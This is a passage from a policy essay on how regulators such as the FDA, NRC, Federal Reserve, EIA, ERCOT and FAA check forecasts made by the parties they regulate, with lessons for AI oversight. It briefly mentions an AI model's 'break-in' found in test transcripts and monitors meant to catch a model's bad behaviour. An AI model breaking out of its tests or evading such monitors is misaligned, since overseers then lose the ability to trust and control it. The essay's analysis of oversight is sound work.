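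Chile was an exception. Since the early 2000s, panels of independent experts there have estimated the economy's long-run growth and the long-run price of copper, on which the country's public finances depend heavily. The government must use their estimates to set its budget target, and Frankel found that its official forecasts were not too optimistic on average, even in booms.

Many countries have since created fiscal councils, independent bodies that make or check official forecasts. Frankel and Schreger found less bias in euro-area countries where an independent institution provided the budget forecasts. Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues reported in *Independent fiscal councils* (2019) that EU countries with councils had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts.

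These studies can't show how much of the difference the councils caused, because countries choose whether to create them. Suppose half of all countries overestimate their budget balance by 0.5% of GDP and the other half by 1.5%. If only the more accurate half create councils, a comparison will show a benefit of one percentage point even if the councils do nothing. Comparing the same country before and after doesn't fully solve this, because governments often create a council after a crisis has exposed very bad forecasts, and the next few forecasts would probably have been better anyway. Since 2013, EU law has required euro-area governments to base their budgets on growth forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. This gave countries less choice, but other budget rules changed at about the same time. The Gujarat trial is much stronger evidence that independence can reduce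 bias, because the factories did not choose their group.

AI regulators would find it hard to copy the yearly scoring of governments' forecasts. Every country gets a growth figure and a budget balance each year, and statisticians largely agree on how to calculate them. Growth also usually stays within a few percentage points of its average, so even a mediocre outside forecaster will not be wildly wrong. But developers' forecasts, like governments', probably become more biased the further ahead they look. Governments' bias grew from 0.2% of GDP in one-year forecasts to 1.5% in three-year forecasts, and a developer's long-range forecasts are likewise the hardest to check and the easiest to slant.

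An independent forecaster also needs its own information. In *Fiscal forecast errors* (2013), Rossana Merola and Javier Pérez examined forecasts for 15 European countries and found signs that those from the European Commission and the OECD shared some of the governments' political bias. One likely reason is that both organisations relied partly on information from the governments. An AI forecasting council that got its data from developers would have the same problem, even if its staff were independent.

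## How other regulators make or check forecasts themselves

Several older regulators don't have to take a company's prediction on trust. Some collect the raw data behind it and redo the calculation. Others make their own forecasts, or reduce the company's figure by a percentage based on past experience. By contrast, the US aviation regulator left most of the safety work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other.

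### Reanalysing drug trials

A drug company that applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is in effect predicting, from a few trials, what its drug will do for future patients. It has to submit records for individual patients along with its own analysis, so the FDA's doctors and statisticians can analyze the data themselves. An archived FDA guide, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, describes a review as "likely to involve a reanalysis". For example, a medical reviewer may disagree with the company about which patients to include and ask a statistician to redo the analysis.

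Suppose 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo. In the drug group, 20 drop out, mostly because of side effects, and 48 of the remaining 80 improve. In the placebo group, 5 drop out, and 45 of the remaining 95 improve. If the company counts only people who finished, it can report improvement in 60% of patients on the drug and 47% on the placebo. A reviewer who counts dropouts as failures gets 48% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. The reviewer couldn't calculate these figures from the two percentages in the company's summary alone.

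The FDA also checks whether the records are accurate. Its reviewers help choose which trial sites inspectors visit, and the agency reviews deaths and serious side effects patient by patient, according to a National Academies account of these audits. This takes reviewers a lot of time. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally relied much more on companies' own analyses.

The FDA's scrutiny often delays a drug. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* covers 302 first applications for new drugs between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them at the first attempt and almost three quarters eventually. Many of its objections were about which dose the company had chosen or how it had measured the drug's success.

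But an independent analysis protects the public only if the people making the decision follow it. Biogen had stopped both main trials of its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm early. One then appeared to show a benefit, and the other failed. Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'* describes how the FDA's own statisticians opposed approval. The agency approved the drug anyway in 2021, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. The health department's inspector general reviewed 24 drugs that had gone through the same faster approval route as Aduhelm and had concerns about three. The FDA had overridden its own reviewers or outside advisers on all three, and two are now off the market.

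Publishing a regulator's reanalysis would make it harder to ignore. *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* (Craven, 2025) reports that researchers at China's National Cancer Center want regulators to publish their reviews of the primary data in journals, next to the company's results.

In AI, the closest equivalent to patient records is the full set of transcripts from a model's tests. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only while preparing such transcripts for METR, so giving regulators a right to raw records could be useful even if officials read only a sample.

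The FDA also relies less on companies' forecasts because it sees drugs years before they go on sale. A company must apply before it first tests a new drug on people, and the FDA has 30 days to stop the trial. Larger trials follow, and the agency sees results from each stage. An AI regulator could require results from small training runs before a large one, and from early versions of the model before the next stage of training. The EU's advance notice provides much less, since it mainly contains an estimate of compute. However, the stages of AI training would be much closer together than those of drug trials, and a 30-day review could take up most of the time between them.

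### Recalculating reactor accidents

Nuclear companies have to predict how a reactor would behave in accidents that nobody can stage at full size. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can check these predictions with its own simulation programs, which it describes in *Independent Confirmatory Calculations*. SCALE and PARCS calculate the nuclear reaction and the power it produces. FAST calculates the temperature, pressure and deformation of the fuel. TRACE calculates how water and heat would move through the reactor after, say, a pipe break. MELCOR covers severe accidents, including how much radioactive material would escape.

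One legal limit is that the metal casing around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) when a reactor loses cooling water. Suppose a company calculates a peak of 1,950°F and NRC staff, using TRACE, get 2,050°F. The design passes on either figure. But if the fuel were a new type and the staff thought their figure could be wrong by 200°F in either direction, the true peak could be 2,250°F, and they might make the plant run at lower power until better data arrived. The NRC expects its calculations for new fuels to be more uncertain because fewer experiments have been done on them.

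The NRC can use its codes this way because researchers have spent decades comparing them with experiments and real events. The NRC's many assessments include comparisons with staged pipe breaks in a small American test reactor and with events at Ringhals, a working Swedish power plant. Foreign regulators receive the codes in return for testing them and reporting errors, according to the NRC. But there is little evidence for the worst accidents. According to an older NRC assessment of MELCOR, no experiment has reproduced every feature of a severe accident, and only the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island supplied data at full scale.

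The NRC owns the codes, but much of the data comes from outside the agency. For the new fuels, the Department of Energy, an industry research institute and the fuel makers are supplying measurements. If a fuel maker's measurements were wrong, the NRC's calculation could be wrong in the same way.

A government could not write an equivalent of TRACE for AI today, because scaling laws predict a model's loss and not its abilities. But a regulator could ask for the results of a developer's small training runs and fit its own curve to them, as Epoch AI did with DeepMind's published results. This would at least catch careless or selective curve-fitting.

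### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses its own models to estimate how large banks would fare in a severe recession. Each year it designs a hypothetical recession, collects detailed data from the banks on their loans and investments, and projects each bank's income and losses over nine quarters. The Fed mostly estimates the losses itself, which leaves much less room for the bias that the previous section described in banks' internal models.

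In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10% and share prices fall by 58%. The Federal Reserve (2026) projects that the 32 banks tested would lose nearly $708 billion and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. Normally, a bank must hold extra capital equal to the fall in its ratio plus a year of planned dividends, or 2.5% if that is higher. For a bank with the average fall of 1.6 points and dividends worth 0.5 points, the sum is 2.1%, so it would have to hold the 2.5% minimum.

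The Fed did not use the 2026 results this way. In February it froze the banks' existing requirements until 2027 because it was still changing the tests. Banking groups had sued in December 2024 for more say in how the tests work. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models in full and take public comments on them, and it finalized the change on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes to cut yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level, according to a Chinese news report, 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

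Supporters of openness have a good case. One argued in a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025) that openness would give people confidence in the tests' fairness and that outside comments would improve the models. A mistake in a secret model can last for years, and a bank that cannot see the model cannot show that its requirement is wrong.

Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicts that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. He also expects banks to complain only about the features that raise their requirements, which would gradually make the tests easier. He adds that banks may stop developing their own ways of judging risk and manage their business to suit the Fed's models.

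Some evidence supports the second point. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) lists three main updates for this year, two of which match changes the Fed had accepted when Morgan Stanley challenged its stress test result. One of those two lowered the assumed losses on certain loans. The Fed says the new assumption fits historical data, and it may well be right. But a bank whose result was too generous would not have challenged it. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) complained that the Fed had made several changes that softened the test without making the changes needed to keep it realistic.

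By Barr's figures, the new loss models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in 2024 or 2025. The Fed's proposal largely offset this with a new revenue model that projects less revenue for banks. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the revenue model uses the industry's own estimates of some income and costs, and banks now have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. If he is right, the Fed has brought some of the old dependence back into a test that was meant to avoid it. The Fed may still fix the problem, since it asked for comments on a better model for part of this income on the day of the final vote.

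Gaming would be a bigger danger in AI. A bank can exploit a published model only by changing its loans or hedges, which costs money and carries risk. A developer that knows a government's test tasks can simply add similar ones to its training data.

The idea of a common scenario is easier to borrow. A regulator could ask every developer to forecast the test scores its systems would reach by the same date with the same amount of compute. Officials would make their own estimates for that scenario and ask each company to explain any large difference. Their estimates would be poor at first because they would have only a few comparable generations of models to learn from, while the Fed has decades of data on loan losses.

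### A separate forecaster for energy

In the early 1970s the US government relied on industry for estimates of how much oil and gas the country had left. The American Gas Association published the gas figures and the American Petroleum Institute the oil figures, both drawing on experts who worked for producers. The gas figures were falling, and producers cited the shortage as a reason to lift federal limits on gas prices, so low estimates helped the companies that supplied them. In the mid-1970s, Federal Trade Commission staff alleged that producers were underreporting. After the 1973 oil embargo, many in Congress no longer trusted the industry's numbers.

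Congress created the Energy Information Administration (EIA) in 1977, inside the new Department of Energy. The founding law gives it unusual independence. Its head can collect and analyse information without permission from anyone else in the department, and can publish "statistical or forecasting technical reports" without approval from any other federal official. Companies must answer its surveys and can be penalised if they refuse. The president still appoints the head, and Congress sets the budget.

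The EIA soon ran its own survey of reserves. For 1977, its gas figure was almost the same as the industry's (a little over 200 trillion cubic feet), and its oil figure was about 8% higher. The definitions differed slightly, and producers may have become more careful once they were suspected. But the gas figures, which had caused most of the distrust, were apparently about right by then. The industry groups stopped publishing their series a couple of years later. Congress then had an estimate that both sides could use, although the underlying numbers still came from companies' engineers, who now had a legal duty to answer.

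The EIA is independent, but it has not been good at foreseeing new technology. Its long-range outlooks in the 2000s largely missed the shale gas boom, and for years they underestimated solar power. An official AI forecaster would probably make the same kind of mistake, since trend lines fail when someone finds a better method. But it would at least have no reason to err in one direction, and its record would be public.

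Governments could copy the EIA's survey powers fairly quickly, because a survey doesn't need settled science. An AI survey could require developers to report every quarter on their planned training runs, spending on compute and the scores of their internal models. The main difficulty is the small number of developers. The EIA can protect a company's secrets by publishing totals for hundreds of firms. If only two companies were planning training runs above a certain size, each could subtract its own figure from the published total and learn the other's. An AI agency would therefore have to share some of its results only with other officials.

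Its independence would also depend on money, because staff cuts can stop a forecast from being published without any official censoring it. The EIA reportedly lost about a third of its roughly 350 staff in 2025, and it did not publish that year's international outlook.

### Discounting data-centre forecasts in Texas

Public grid planners routinely cut the forecasts of electricity demand they receive from AI companies and their suppliers. Planners have to know how much electricity new data centres will use before building power lines, but developers usually request far more than they need. A request costs little, a developer may make the same one in several places before choosing a site, and asking for more power keeps the developer's options open.

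In Texas, utilities collect these requests and pass them to ERCOT, the grid operator. Some projects have signed a contract. For others, a utility executive signs a letter attesting that the demand is likely to appear. ERCOT's *Long Term Load Forecast Update 2025-2031 and Methodology Changes* (2025) explains that, after a 2023 state law, ERCOT had to accept such letters as reasonable when planning power lines. By 2025 the utilities' figures implied peak demand of 218 gigawatts (GW) in 2031, up from a record of about 85.5 GW in 2023.

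ERCOT looked at what had happened to earlier requests. Of the demand in officers' letters that was due to start in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025. Data centres due to start between 2022 and 2024 used only 49.8% of the power they had requested. Haesler (2025), in *2025 RTP Load Update*, gives the resulting calculation for a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre that has a letter but no contract:

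100 MW × 55.4% × 49.8% = 27.6 MW

A factory with the same letter would count as 55.4 MW, and any project with a signed contract would count as the full 100 MW. The state's utility commission granted an exception to let ERCOT use these figures, which lowered the 2031 forecast to 150–156 GW.

The two factors are sensible but rough. The first counts a project due in December 2024 that opened in April 2025 as a failure, although a four-month delay should hardly matter to planners for 2031. Multiplying the factors is right only if the second measures how much power a data centre uses once it is running. If it includes sites that were late or never opened, the calculation counts delays and cancellations twice. Contracts are also an imperfect guide. ERCOT's original method, described in its *Long-term Load Forecast* (2025), cut data centres with contracts to 49.8% as well.

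A known discount also gives developers a reason to inflate their requests. A developer that wants ERCOT to plan for 100 MW, and knows ERCOT will count only 27.6% of the load in its letter, can ask for 362 MW. The same spiral of inflation and discounting makes exact numbers worthless in the theory of cheap talk.

The requests did keep growing, though mostly because of the AI boom. In April 2026 the utilities' data produced a forecast of 367,790 MW for 2032, more than four times the 2023 record. When ERCOT published the forecast, its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said he believed it was too high, and few of the companies and officials involved found it credible for planning, according to ERCOT (2026). ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the commission two ways to adjust it. One was an updated discount, based on how many of the data centres expected to be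 running by March 2026 had actually started. The other was to count only large users that qualified for "Batch Zero", the first group of projects that ERCOT would study together under stricter criteria.

ERCOT recommended Batch Zero as the firmer starting point, and the commission chose it in June. After a year of discounting by historical averages, Texas began asking which projects had met real conditions. In July, however, a preliminary submission to the national reliability body still used the previous year's large-project figures as a placeholder (ERCOT, 2026).

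Governor Greg Abbott then went much further, pausing all new data-centre connections on 3 August until the state had audited every request (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Projects that do not disclose their owners and finances could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The audit should expose many speculative requests, but it also delays honest developers, and the research firm BloombergNEF warned that it could cost projects up to $15 billion.

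Ohio's regulators found a simpler way to screen data centres' requests for power. In 2025 they let the utility AEP Ohio charge new data centres for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not. Requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some real projects may have gone to other states, but companies had evidently requested much of the power only because asking was free.

AI regulators could not yet calculate a discount like ERCOT's. ERCOT had many similar projects with dates and measurable outcomes, but few of developers' public capability forecasts can be checked against results yet. The Ohio approach would work without a track record, because a regulator could give more weight to a forecast that matches a developer's signed contracts for chips and power. But such contracts are evidence of how much a company expects to train and sell, and are little help in predicting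 which dangerous abilities will appear.

### Boeing's assessment of its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. For decades it has let manufacturers' employees do much of the testing and paperwork on its behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that did this, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. The FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

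The MAX had new software called MCAS, which acted on a reading from a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing's safety assessment relied on a prediction that if MCAS malfunctioned, pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about the test, although Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency knew about it.

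Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some FAA specialists who needed to know about this change were unaware of it. A review by experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, published in October 2019, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who were acting for the government.

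A faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and all 189 people on board died. In December the FAA's own staff estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. As with the FDA's statisticians, their analysis did not decide the outcome. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, partly because it expected a warning to pilots to reduce the risk in the meantime. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157 people.

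Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system of delegation was sound and that the FAA had followed its procedures. Flying also became far safer during the decades when manufacturers did much of this work, and the FAA could never have hired enough engineers to do it all. Delegation works if the regulator understands an aircraft well enough to know which work to keep for itself, but the FAA did not understand the MAX that well. Boeing decided how to describe MCAS, and its description made it look unimportant.

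Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers, and managers may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate the key safety findings for critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how people will behave. The law also stopped the agency from rewarding its own staff for meeting a manufacturer's schedule.

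These changes have helped only partly. In 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against these employees. A month earlier, a manufacturing fault had caused a fuselage panel to blow off a MAX in flight. Since September 2025 the FAA and Boeing have alternated weeks signing off some finished aircraft, which gives the agency a regular chance to compare Boeing's standards with its own.

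AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had, because they usually run their own threshold tests and in most places nobody has to approve the result. The rule about assumptions is the most useful one to copy. If a developer argues that a model is safe because its monitors will catch bad behaviour within minutes, a regulator could insist on testing that claim before accepting any assessment that relies on it.

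### What AI regulators could borrow

The NRC's approach depends most on stable science. Its codes work because water boils the same way in every reactor, and no equivalent regularity links training compute to dangerous abilities. The Fed and ERCOT depend more on long or plentiful records, which AI regulators do not have but could build up. Aviation has both, but the FAA's oversight still failed once it stopped looking closely enough.

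The FDA's right to patient records and the EIA's surveys depend much less on either. They rest on legal powers, and a legislature could create similar ones for AI within a year or two. With raw data, officials would be guessing from the same evidence as developers, though that would not make their forecasts accurate.

The power to refuse approval makes a regulator's other powers work better. A drug company that withholds data can't sell its drug, so the FDA rarely has to prove that anything is missing. An AI regulator without that power has to know what to ask for. However, refusing approval makes patients or customers wait longer for a good product, and the power to refuse gives a regulator no leverage over a company that never plans to release its model.

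Industry funding seems to matter less than one might expect. The FDA and the NRC rely largely on fees from the companies they regulate, but those companies cannot choose their reviewer or withhold the fee after a bad result, as Gujarat's factories could.

The staff figures in the table are approximate and cover whole agencies, most of whose employees do other work.

| Institution | Staff | Main funding | Data powers | Can it refuse approval? | What its method needs |
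|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Nearly 20,000 before cuts in 2025 | Taxes and company fees, roughly half each | Patient-level trial data and site inspections | Yes | Controlled trials before sale |
| NRC | Just under 3,000 in early 2025 | Mostly fees from nuclear companies | Full design and test data, inspections | Yes | Well-understood physics and decades of experiments |
| Federal Reserve | About 3,000 at the Board, plus examiners at regional banks | Its own investment income and charges on large banks | Detailed regular data on loans and trading | It sets capital requirements and can limit dividends | Decades of loan losses |
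| EIA | About 350 before cuts in 2025 | Annual budget from Congress | Mandatory surveys | No | Legal powers and steady funding |
| ERCOT | Roughly 1,000 | Fee on electricity | Requests and attestations passed on by utilities | It can delay or limit connections, under the state commission | Many past projects with known results |
| FAA | More than 40,000, of whom about 45 oversaw Boeing's delegated work on the MAX | Mostly taxes on air travel | Design data and inspections, with stronger disclosure duties since 2020 | Yes | Mature engineering, and enough experts to know what to check |
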